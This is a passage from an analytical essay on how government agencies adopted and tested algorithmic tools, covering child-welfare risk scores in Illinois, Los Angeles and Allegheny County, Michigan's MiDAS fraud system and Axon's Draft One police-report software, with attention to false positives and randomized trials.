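The faulty records don't excuse the purchase either, because Illinois could have discovered the faults with a test before signing. It could have had Eckerd score children from, say, 2013, using only what the department knew at the time, and checked the scores against what had happened to those children by 2015. The test would have cost little and led to no family visits. It would have revealed the missing links between siblings, and the 100% scores would have looked absurd beside the actual outcomes.

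Illinois dropped the software, but Walker kept the human reviews, the part of the Florida programme that Eckerd had always described as essential. Eckerd had trained 15 of the department's staff and three supervisors to analyse cases, and Walker said the training was useful. The team went on to review about 2,700 families who were receiving services at home.

### Los Angeles tests a rival

Los Angeles County didn't buy the Florida tool. Its child welfare department worked with SAS, a large analytics company, on a competing tool called AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment). In a test, the software scored children from 0 to 1,000 using old records from which the county had removed the names, so the test affected no families.

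LAist, a local news site, reported that AURA had correctly identified the most serious cases 76% of the time. Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making® and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety*, told the county's board of supervisors that it had correctly flagged 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829. Only about 4% of its flags were right.

The 76% and 4% figures are both correct and describe the same test. *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, a column in the Chronicle of Social Change, the trade publication that had praised the Florida programme, explains that the 171 children were 76% of those who died or suffered severe injuries, and that AURA found them by flagging the top tenth of referrals. This implies about 225 harmed children among 40,000 referrals, of whom the software missed about 54. A reader who takes "76% accurate" to mean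 that three out of four flagged children were in serious danger would overestimate that share by a factor of almost 18.

The column presents AURA as a spectacular success, and by one measure it was quite good. Flagged children were nearly eight times as likely to come to serious harm as the average referred child, and picking the same number of children at random would have found about 22 of the 225. Most flags were wrong mainly because the outcome was so rare, as in the earlier example of an imaginary agency with 100,000 families.

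Nash, a retired judge who led the county's Office of Child Protection, objected that so many false positives could overwhelm a system with limited staff. Nobody outside SAS could see how the software weighed its variables. The county dropped AURA. Dropping it may have been a mistake if a flag only prompted a supervisor to reread the file, since reading 23 files to find one child in grave danger may be a good use of time.

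The county also never ran the same test on its existing tool, Structured Decision Making, a questionnaire that caseworkers fill in to rate a family's risk. Nash's report found that of the children who later died, 142 had been in families rated high or very high risk and 112 in families rated low or moderate. That analysis covered only cases with bad outcomes, so it can't show how many families the questionnaire wrongly rated as high risk. Los Angeles rejected AURA for its false alarms without knowing whether the questionnaire produced more.

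Still, the test let the supervisors see the number of hits next to the number of false alarms before any caseworker got a score, which Illinois's purchase did not. Nash also proposed that, for any future tool, the county decide beforehand what it is predicting and how staff will use the result, make the design public, and have independent evaluators track the balance between false positives and missed cases.

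### Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, did more checking than any other agency discussed here. In 2014 it invited competing proposals for a risk model and chose a team of academics led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county awarded one contract to evaluate how staff used the tool and another, to a Stanford professor, to evaluate its effects. It also commissioned an ethics review and published the results. Stanford researchers later carried out a second evaluation.

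Since August 2016, the tool has helped the staff who take reports of suspected neglect decide which ones to investigate. It uses county records, such as past contact with child welfare, jail and mental health services, to score each report from 1 to 20. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. Reports that meet the state's legal definition of abuse go to an investigator regardless of score.

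The best recent evidence on the tool's effects is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), which compares reports from before and after the county introduced the tool, between 2010 and 2020. Before then, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in how often the county removed children from their homes within three months, by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The results for removals were similar when the researchers used reports that the county must always investigate as a comparison group. False positives and missed cases fell for both Black and white children.

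Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, the same weakness as in PredPol's trials. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the county's own summary of earlier research, reports a larger cut in the racial gap in removals, 73%. The two studies measure removals somewhat differently, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a buyer elsewhere should not plan on the larger one.

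A deeper problem is that the score estimates the chance that the county will place a child in foster care within two years, as NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* explains. The county's website describes it as the likelihood that the child will experience harm in that time. The agency and the courts decide on placements. If they remove children from poor or disabled parents too readily, a tool that accurately predicts those removals will score such families as dangerous, and those scores will count as correct in the evaluation. Rittenhouse and colleagues also used later removals to decide which investigations had been mistakes.

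Critics have focused on disability. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union and found that it could disadvantage parents with disabilities, partly because using county mental health services could raise a family's score (*How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, 2023). Critical reports and research on such tools had also drawn the Justice Department's attention. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the department's attorneys contacted a lawyer experienced in cases involving disabled family members. The lawyer then filed a discrimination complaint for the Hackneys, a couple whose daughter the county had put in foster care. In Fortune (2023), a county spokesman said that the Justice Department had not contacted the county and that earlier evaluations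 had raised no concerns about including such data.

The Hackneys have since sued, naming only people as defendants. According to Wexler's group, NCCPR (2026), their lawyers say that a caseworker told them "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". If the caseworker did say this, someone used a score meant for screening phone reports to justify taking a child, much as Illinois caseworkers received scores meant for trained reviewers.

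Allegheny's staff do not seem to follow the score blindly, though. When a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores for a time, researchers found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite an experiment elsewhere by Grimon and Mills that randomized child protection workers' access to a risk score. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell when workers had the score. That is a much better reason to try such a tool than three quiet years in one county, because the comparison is fair and injuries don't depend on the agency's own decisions.

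### Risk scores and AI notes by 2026

When Illinois gave up Rapid Safety Feedback in 2017, Eckerd said seven other states were using versions of it. The American Civil Liberties Union later counted at least 11 states with some kind of predictive tool in child welfare, according to StateScoop's *Won't somebody think of the children*. Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that worries about racial disparities had stalled the spread of such tools.

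Los Angeles County has returned to the idea with more safeguards. The county DCFS's *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) describes a trial in three offices in which supervisors used risk information to decide which investigations needed closer attention. The research firm Mathematica gathered data from staff. One stated aim was to find reporting patterns that led to unnecessary investigations of Black families. The county has since said that the model "continues to show promise".

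A newer kind of AI in social work, used by some councils in Britain, records and transcribes visits and drafts the case record. Courts and later caseworkers rely on those records, and so does any risk model that an agency adds afterwards. If the software invents a remark about a parent's drinking, the error could affect the family for years. This risk can be overlooked because the software doesn't score anyone and its obvious success story is the hours it saves.

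An agency can test these tools more easily than a forecast of child deaths, because it doesn't have to wait for a rare event. It could pick at random which of a few hundred visits get an AI draft, let social workers write up the others as usual, and have someone check both sets of notes against the recordings, counting false and missing statements. Any estimate of the time saved should subtract the time social workers spend correcting the drafts.

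## MiDAS: automated fraud findings against unemployed people in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, usually without any employee looking at the case. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, issued decisions itself, whereas PredPol's and Eckerd's software had only advised police officers and caseworkers. The agency then collected money from people's wages and tax refunds.

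### How the system found fraud

American unemployment benefits are for people who lose a job through no fault of their own, so someone who quit or is still working usually can't claim them. MiDAS searched the agency's records for claimants who seemed to have quit or to still be working. The agency did not publish the system's rules, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes several that lawyers for the accused worked out.

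One MiDAS rule took a worker's earnings for part of a quarter and spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 at the start of 2015, lost the job in early February and claimed benefits. The agency divided the earnings by 13 and concluded that Grifka had made $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks without work. The same thing could happen to almost anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter and applied for benefits straight away.

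Another MiDAS rule treated the employer as right when worker and employer disagreed. Carmelita Colvin, a cleaner near Detroit, believed her company had let her go, but the company reported that she had quit. The agency billed her more than $13,000, and in 2017 a sheriff's office refused her a job because of the fraud charge. When the employer finally testified, in late 2019, she said she had relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers. A judge dismissed the case a few months later.

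When MiDAS found a conflict, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed 10 days for a reply. Many people never saw it because they had stopped checking the account when their benefits ended. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals ruling, claimants were found to have committed fraud if they failed to return the form or chose certain multiple-choice answers. A letter followed, often to an old address because the system was reviewing claims up to six years old. After 30 days without an appeal, the state could start taking wages and tax refunds. In one month of 2014, the agency failed to answer about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls it received.

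Michigan also had the country's harshest penalty for unemployment fraud, 400%. Someone overpaid by $100 had to return it and pay another $400, as a lawyer explained in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017). In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a lawyer who represented some of the accused, mentions clients with bills as high as $100,000.

MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed chains of questions that people write in advance, rather than machine learning, in which a system works out its own rules from past cases. Route Fifty's *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (2013) reported that the state chose analytics software from SAS in early 2013 to spot suspicious claims before paying them, but the appeals court's summary attributes the disputed fraud findings to fixed rules. People who reserve the term AI for systems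 that learn wouldn't apply it to MiDAS. Fixed rules are also the easiest kind to check, and anyone who thought through the rule on quarterly wages could have seen its flaw without running the software.

MiDAS also applied its rules to incomplete records. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a republished Detroit Free Press investigation, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted data while moving it from its 30-year-old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had truthfully told the agency about quitting a job less than two months before MiDAS started, but MiDAS accused Kester of fraud. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, but it went into a separate document system that MiDAS couldn't read.

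### What passed for proof

According to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency proclaimed MiDAS a huge success soon after the launch, saying it had come in on time and under budget and was finding fraud that the old system had missed. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and the agency's revenue from fraud findings and fines grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Michigan Public's *State review* puts the penalty fund at about $155 million by the end of 2016, when legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

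These totals do not show the system's precision, the share of its fraud findings that were correct. Suppose the old system had produced 1,000 findings a year and 800 were right. If the new one produces 5,000 and only 15% are right, it catches 750 real cases of fraud, fewer than before, while the agency reports five times as much fraud.

The money collected was an even worse measure, because a wrong finding could bring in as much as a correct one if the person didn't appeal. The 400% penalty increased the amount in both cases, so accusing more innocent people could make the system's financial results look better.

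In 2013 the agency described its new system in a self-nomination to the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), an association of the officials who run states' technology. That year NASCIO (2013) honoured Michigan for "Unemployment Insurance Agency Overpayment Recovery". NASCIO scheduled the presentation for October 14, two weeks after MiDAS began deciding fraud cases by itself, so the judges can't have seen any evidence about those decisions. They may have been honouring the agency's wider efforts to recover overpayments, since the award's title doesn't mention MiDAS.

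CSG Government Solutions, a contractor that helped manage the project, reviewed the system twice in 2014 and mostly praised its efficiency. In both reports, CSG also mentioned trouble with the converted records. In May, it wrote that for older cases "source documentation is often no longer available". The missing documents should have worried the agency, which was using those cases to fine people, but CSG was measuring the speed of the work.

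### Budget pressure came first

Michigan bought MiDAS under financial pressure, not because of a rescue or an arrest. The 2008 recession had pushed the state's unemployment to 15.3%, and by 2010 its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and hadn't collected fraud penalties for more than three years. In March 2011, Governor Rick Snyder signed a law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and funded fraud detection software.

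The agency also had sound reasons to replace the mainframe. It wanted to pay the right people, answer claims faster and save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. It paid over $40 million under contract, unlike the users of Clearview's free accounts. The publicity did include a large total, as Route Fifty's article on the SAS purchase cited $10.3 billion in improper unemployment payments nationwide in 2012. That figure exaggerates how much fraud there was to find, because improper payments include honest mistakes, which make up most of them according to Michele Gilman, a law professor who works on benefits cases.

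Budget pressure probably explains the purchase better than any success story does. The impressive totals mattered more afterwards, when the agency had to decide whether to believe complaints. Auditors had already said the agency was missing overpayments, so officials could easily take a fivefold rise as a sign that the new system was working. The state also had a financial reason not to look too closely.

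As early as April 29, 2014, the judge in Kester's case blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". By July another judge had thrown out a finding because MiDAS couldn't read the information the agency had collected. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings. The other 92% included cases that judges sent back or modified, so not all of those people were cleared. Still, if the agency had reviewed 20 random automatic findings in the first month, it would probably have found that about 17 were wrong. The agency didn't stop the automatic findings until August 2015, after nearly two years.

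### Four error rates

Accounts of MiDAS give its error rate as 93%, 85%, 70% or 44%. All four come from the state's own reviews, but they cover different sets of cases.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic findings, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Automatic findings, full review (2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 (85%) |
| Findings that also went to an investigator (2017) | 22,589 | about 9,900 (44%) |
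| Both groups in the 2017 review | 62,784 | about 44,000 (70%) |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), and the percentages in the next two rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 93% figure came out first and is the most widely repeated. Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 findings, but the correct figure for those findings is 70%.

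It isn't clear why the reversal rate for automatic findings fell from 93% to 85%. If the full review included all the cases from the first one, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768. But the categories changed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's February statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with legislature* (2017), listed about 22,000 automatic cases and 28,000 with some staff involvement. Six months later the agency reported 40,195 and 22,589. Perhaps it moved cases in which staff had done almost nothing into the automatic group. It may also have switched from counting people to counting cases, since the cases in the final count, including appeals, belonged to 49,910 people. The agency didn't explain the change in its counts.

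The agency's figures leave out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process. They also depend on what the agency counted as an error. The agency said that in most of the findings it reversed, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. If that is right, MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than its error rate suggests, and an agency could have used it to send people a letter asking for the extra money back. Michigan used it to accuse people of lying and demand five times that amount. Those accusations depended on whether people had intended to commit fraud, which the system had no good way of judging.

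The agency was also reviewing its own mistakes. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed people at the University of Michigan, told WDET in 2017 that hundreds of cases were still open and that the agency was contesting cases in which people had learned of the charge more than a year late. In 2020 the clinic's next director told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the accused.

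MiDAS started 22,589 cases and passed them to investigators, and all of them ended in a fraud penalty. When the agency later reviewed these cases, it withdrew 44% of the fraud findings. Because this was the error rate after investigators had done their work, it should worry anyone who thinks a human reviewer makes an automated system safe.

Investigators may still have helped. They may have cleared people who wouldn't appear in the count, and their findings were reversed about half as often as the automatic ones. But cases weren't assigned at random, and those that went to investigators may have been stronger to begin with. Investigators also faced the same obstacles as the software: original documents had disappeared, claimants hadn't seen the questionnaires, and agency policy already treated silence as fraud. Reviewers who work from the same rules and records as the software will repeat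 many of its mistakes.

People can also become reluctant to overrule a computer. Charette cites a system that rated American veterans' disabilities and set their benefits too high, yet staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings. An agency that relies on human review therefore has to test its reviewers too, for example by giving them some files that it knows the computer got wrong.

### The vendor's reply

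Kohl quotes the company that built the system as claiming it worked as the state intended. The company said officials told it, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now," only after newspapers reported on the matter.

FAST Enterprises, which supplied and configured the software, made a similar argument in court. It said that it only provided software under contract, and that the agency had treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud before FAST was involved. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan accepted the second point in its 2022 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*. Two agency witnesses also testified that no contractor's employee had helped write the questionnaires or notices. CSG cited testimony that the agency alone set the rules.

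The judge nevertheless refused to drop the claims against the two companies. FAST had agreed to develop the templates for all of the system's letters and to make sure they met legal delivery requirements. Another agency manager testified that some FAST employees did help draft the forms. Employees of both companies worked alongside state staff and had state email addresses.

The vendor's defence is partly convincing, because the agency chose the worst rule and could have switched off the automatic findings at any time. But if the software did exactly what the agency ordered, FAST could have passed every test of whether it had built the product correctly, and thousands of people would still have been falsely accused. Michigan also needed to test whether the rules identified fraud, and neither FAST nor the agency seems to have taken on that job. According to Undark, nobody involved in making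 or approving the system admitted responsibility in the court documents available by 2020. In 2023 the appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors, on the grounds that the procedures hadn't violated any clearly established law.

### Compensation and replacement

In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, and by August the agency was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency committed to keeping the reforms it had made after ending automatic findings. Legislators later cut the fraud penalty to 100%.

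Refunds didn't make up for lost homes, bad credit or bankruptcy. A separate class action sought damages for these losses, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each before legal costs. Most of the accused got nothing from the settlement. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that the state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS started.

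The agency kept using MiDAS, with staff making the final decisions. In November 2022 it chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement, at an estimated cost of $78 million over ten years, according to Michigan Business Network. A year later, in its reply to a fraud audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that the ageing system and the agency's dependence on that system's vendor still limited its ability to make changes.

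In another audit, state auditors found that the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly and set penalties too low about half the time, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The state may have missed $840 million. The agency had earlier fined innocent people, and outsiders discovered both problems.

### Britain and California

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did run a pilot before it relied on a model that scores housing benefit claims by how likely they are to be wrong. Local councils review the claims with high scores. In the pilot, 64% of the flagged claims were wrong. Once the model was in wide use, only about a third were, according to official figures that the Guardian reported in 2024, and more than 200,000 people with correct claims went through a review.

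The pilot may, for example, have picked the most suspicious claims, or claims that nobody had checked for years, which would leave fewer mistakes for later rounds to find. Whatever caused the drop, the department had a number to compare with its results, which Michigan never did. It could have paused after the drop, much as Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model after a disappointing pilot. A flag in Britain also led to a review instead of a fine, so a precision of one in three may be tolerable there if the department compares it with a random sample of claims.

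During the pandemic, criminals stole billions of dollars in unemployment benefits from California, and in December 2020 the state's Employment Development Department hired Thomson Reuters to score existing claims for fraud. The department then stopped payments on about 1.1 million of them. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, reported in 2022 that the department had later confirmed about 600,000 of those claims as legitimate.

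At most 45% of the flags were therefore correct, and the true figure is probably lower because some genuine claimants may have given up before proving their identity. Anyone who saw only the number of payments stopped would have thought the software had caught 1.1 million frauds.

The department had much better reason to hurry than Michigan did, because the fraud was real and enormous. But it could still have checked a random sample of 400 flagged claims before stopping the rest, and it would have found that about 220 were legitimate. Officials could then have decided whether to keep paying people while checking their identities, knowing that more than half of those they cut off would be entitled to the money.

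## Draft One: police reports drafted by AI

Draft One uses audio from an officer's body camera to write the first version of a police report. Axon, the world's largest maker of body cameras and stun guns, launched it in April 2024, and its main promise was that the tool would save time. That promise is easy to check, because police records systems already log when an officer opens a report and when they submit it.

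### From recording to report

Axon's software turns the recording into a transcript. The officer then enters basic facts, such as the type of crime, its severity and whether police made an arrest. A large language model, a program that composes text by predicting likely wording, combines these facts with the transcript to write a narrative. Draft One processes the recording's audio but not its video, so a draft can't mention the smell of alcohol on a driver's breath unless somebody said it aloud. Bracketed gaps prompt the officer to add details missing from the audio.

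The officer has to correct the draft and sign a statement that they have reviewed it and made the necessary edits. Axon says departments can also require officers to write a minimum amount themselves, and that the software can insert deliberate errors for them to find. A city spokesman told Westword that officers in Aurora, Colorado, typically paste the draft into a Word document and revise it there before filing it.

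### How Axon sold it

Axon's launch announcement quoted an officer whose department was testing Draft One and whose colleagues supposedly spent 82% less time on reports. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reported that the department was in Fort Collins, Colorado, and that the figure came from officers' own estimates. In Oklahoma City, Sergeant Matt Gilmore tried the software after searching for suspects with a police dog for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, according to Associated Press (2024).

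A January 2025 newsletter from the COPS Office (2025), the part of the US Justice Department that supports local policing, repeated the claim, saying such software could produce "fully detailed reports in minutes". Axon still claimed on its website in October 2026 that Draft One halved writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). The company also says that about 600 departments have used it for some 600,000 reports and saved 300,000 hours, according to *AI Writes the Police Report* by the blogger rawveg. That is half an hour per report, but the figure for hours saved comes from customer surveys.

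Early users can be honest and still give a misleading average. Suppose 100 officers try a tool that saves 30 of them ten minutes per report and adds ten minutes per report for the other 70, who soon stop using it. Everyone still using the tool a month later will truthfully report saving ten minutes, but if the chief then makes it compulsory, the average report will take four minutes longer than it did without the tool. The officers who volunteer first are also likely to be those who enjoy new software, and the company picks which of them to quote.

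### The Manchester trial

In 2024 the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people, asked researchers to test Draft One before it decided whether to adopt the software fully. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and was later published in the Journal of Experimental Criminology. Ian Adams, the criminologist who commented on the Lipps arrest, is a former police officer and had expected the software to save time. Matthew Barter is a lieutenant in the Manchester department. The study had no funding and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest, whereas PredPol's founders had tested their own product.

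The researchers randomly assigned 85 patrol officers who had volunteered for the study, 42 to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Officers with the software watched a 17-minute training video at roll call, with instructions to open a report in the records system before generating the draft. The researchers measured only the number of minutes between opening a report and submitting it. They registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose a method because it gave a more interesting answer.

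Across 755 reports, Draft One made no statistically significant difference. The table shows the main analysis and three checks. Its last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each difference, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without Draft One | Difference with Draft One | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
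| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | 0.4 minutes slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The planned analysis, in the first row, is nearly useless by itself because a few reports evidently stayed open for many hours and swing the average so much that the result is consistent with almost any effect. Leaving out long reports fixes this but could hide a time saving if the software mainly sped up those reports. The most informative check kept all 755 reports and measured the difference in percentages, which gives extreme values less influence. Draft One was 2% faster by this measure, with a range from about 20% faster to 20% slower.

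The claimed savings of 82% and 50% are both far outside that range. A saving of a few minutes per report is within it, and the trial was too small to show whether one exists. Another comparison, of 6,084 reports from a full year, also found no significant change.

One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of evidence, and many already use templates for common offences. If the narrative takes 15 minutes of a 50-minute report, cutting that time by 82% saves about 12 minutes, or a quarter of the total, before counting time spent on corrections. Barter told Forbes, in a passage quoted by Techdirt, that officers spent a lot of time removing irrelevant details, fixing errors and adding missing facts, and that "it was just easier to type the report themselves."

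The trial tested a 2024 language model in one department, with officers who had just learned the tool. Models have improved a lot since then, and officers may get faster with practice, so a department buying the software today should repeat the comparison.

### Feeling faster

The researchers then surveyed the officers. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. In the podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (RTI International, 2026), Adams attributes this to confirmation bias. Officers are short of time, and when a company promises them more of it, they tend to believe that it has delivered. The COPS Office paid for the episode, 16 months after its newsletter praised the software.

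Adams goes a little too far in saying that the data prove those officers wrong. The trial measured an average, so some of them may have been faster while others were slower. But officers without access to Draft One had about the same opinion of its speed, usefulness and effect on quality as officers who had used it, so the users' opinions probably came from what they had expected.

A writer at the ACLU offers another explanation, from a job tidying a messy data set. Writing a program to do it took about as long as doing it by hand, but it was more fun, so it felt shorter. Correcting a draft may similarly feel quicker than writing a report from scratch. An officer also sees the draft appear almost at once, and may not count the minutes spent fixing it.

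### Quality

The speed trial didn't measure the quality of reports, and impressions of quality were even more favourable. Manchester's supervisors noticed that reports were better and more complete. Axon's own study also found better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

Adams and colleagues later took 80 reports from the trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, and gave them to 92 reviewers who had approved police reports for an average of 22 years. The reviewers weren't told which reports involved AI, and they guessed no better than chance. *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026) found no difference in overall quality, but the reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy. The gap would move a typical report from the 50th percentile in accuracy to about the 36th. The AI-assisted reports also used longer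 words and were harder to read.

The accuracy result is not very strong. Its p-value is 0.038, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real difference. The reviewers rated six qualities, so the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is much higher. They also judged how accurate a report seemed, and counting its errors against the recording would be better evidence. Still, the blind reviewers saw none of the improvement that Manchester's supervisors had reported.

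The speed trial had left open the possibility that sergeants would send back fewer AI-assisted reports, saving time later. But the reviewers approved about 22% of reports in both groups, so that benefit didn't appear either.

### What other departments found

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). According to its headline, the reports didn't save time. But in Heber City, Utah, Sergeant Rick Keel said AI report software saved him six to eight hours a week. That is his own estimate, though it could be right for someone who writes many long reports.

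The most favourable study comes from the developers of a similar system. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), users said the software saved them 21.93 minutes per report, or 42%. Despite the figure's precision, the developers don't appear to have timed anyone.

Measured results for other tools are mixed. According to Adams's summary for the ACLU, a different AI tool for writing up incidents added 18.5 minutes per incident. Software that drafts medical notes saved doctors about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, though the doctors had chosen to take part. This is the best reason to think that a drafting tool could eventually save police some time too, but a saving of that size is a small fraction of what Axon advertised.

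Axon's newer product, Form One, fills in fields such as names and addresses, the kind of data entry that the Manchester researchers suspected of taking up most of the time. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the customers Axon promoted most for Draft One, tested Form One for seven months. Many officers found it wasted time, according to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes. It got names and number plates wrong even when the recording was clear, and one officer said a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. This is a reasonable defence, but Axon and the department both declined to provide information that would show whether the tool has improved.

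### Errors and missing drafts

In December 2025 an AI-written report in Heber City stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Axios reported that the body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The city was testing both Draft One and a rival, Code Four. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post citing the local station FOX 13, attributes the error to Draft One.

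Plausible errors are more dangerous than obvious ones because they are easier to miss. In a September 2024 memo, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, described a Draft One report that placed an officer at a scene where the officer hadn't been, according to Criminal Legal News. They told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI, because an officer who signs a report containing such an error has certified something false. The ACLU (2024) pointed out that errors can also build on each other, since the software may mishear a recording before the language model invents details of its own.

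If an officer blames the software for an error, there may be no way to check. Draft One doesn't save its first draft, which disappears once the officer copies the text out and closes the window. An Axon product manager said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since officers don't have to keep every version they type. EFF, which obtained police records and wants departments to stop using such software, replied that an officer using a word processor is the only author, while a Draft One report starts with text the officer didn't write.

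Deleting the drafts also makes the software harder to validate, because a department can't compare them with the final reports to count how often officers corrected an error or signed the text unchanged. Lafayette couldn't list which of its reports had involved Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it requires each one to include a disclosure that staff can search for. Axon also told one Colorado department that, on at least three occasions, a bug had let officers bypass the checks meant to make them read the draft.

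### State laws

Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah's requires a disclaimer on the report and a certification that the officer checked it for accuracy, according to EFF. California's law, SB 524, goes further:

- The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on.

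The full text of California's law (AGORA, *California SB 524*) also bars vendors from selling or sharing police data, except for uses such as the agency's own purposes or a court order. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. KVPR (2025) reported that the police association PORAC had objected that an earlier version would have made departments keep every draft, and that Axon said it was committed to complying with the law. In Wyoming, where three departments were testing AI-drafted reports in August 2026, no law required officers to disclose AI use or keep the original draft, according to SmarterArticles.

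Neither Utah's nor California's law requires anyone to measure the software's errors or the time it saves. But the drafts that California agencies now have to keep would let them make the comparison that Draft One's design had prevented. The claim that the software saves time has persisted despite the Manchester trial. When the governor signed SB 524, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, an announcement from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, said that AI was helping to "streamline" the time police spend on reports.

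### What the trial cost

The Manchester researchers kept costs low by using time stamps that the department already collected, and they published their results about four months after the first training session. Code Four charges $50 per officer per month, so the software would cost about $64,000 a year for Manchester's 106 patrol officers. In *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars*, published in Police Chief Magazine, Barter and Adams have since urged police chiefs to set up a comparison group instead of relying on early adopters' impressions. The officers in Fort Collins may have sincerely believed in their 82%, but Axon could have collected many more testimonials like theirs without including anyone like the 43 officers in Manchester who wrote their own reports and finished about as quickly.

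## One-dollar AI assistants for US federal agencies

In August 2025 the US government began offering its agencies AI assistants for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, arranged the offers through OneGov, a programme it had launched that April to stop agencies signing separate contracts for the same products. The assistants answer questions, summarise documents and draft text. The promised benefit for office workers is less time spent on paperwork, roughly what Axon promised police officers.

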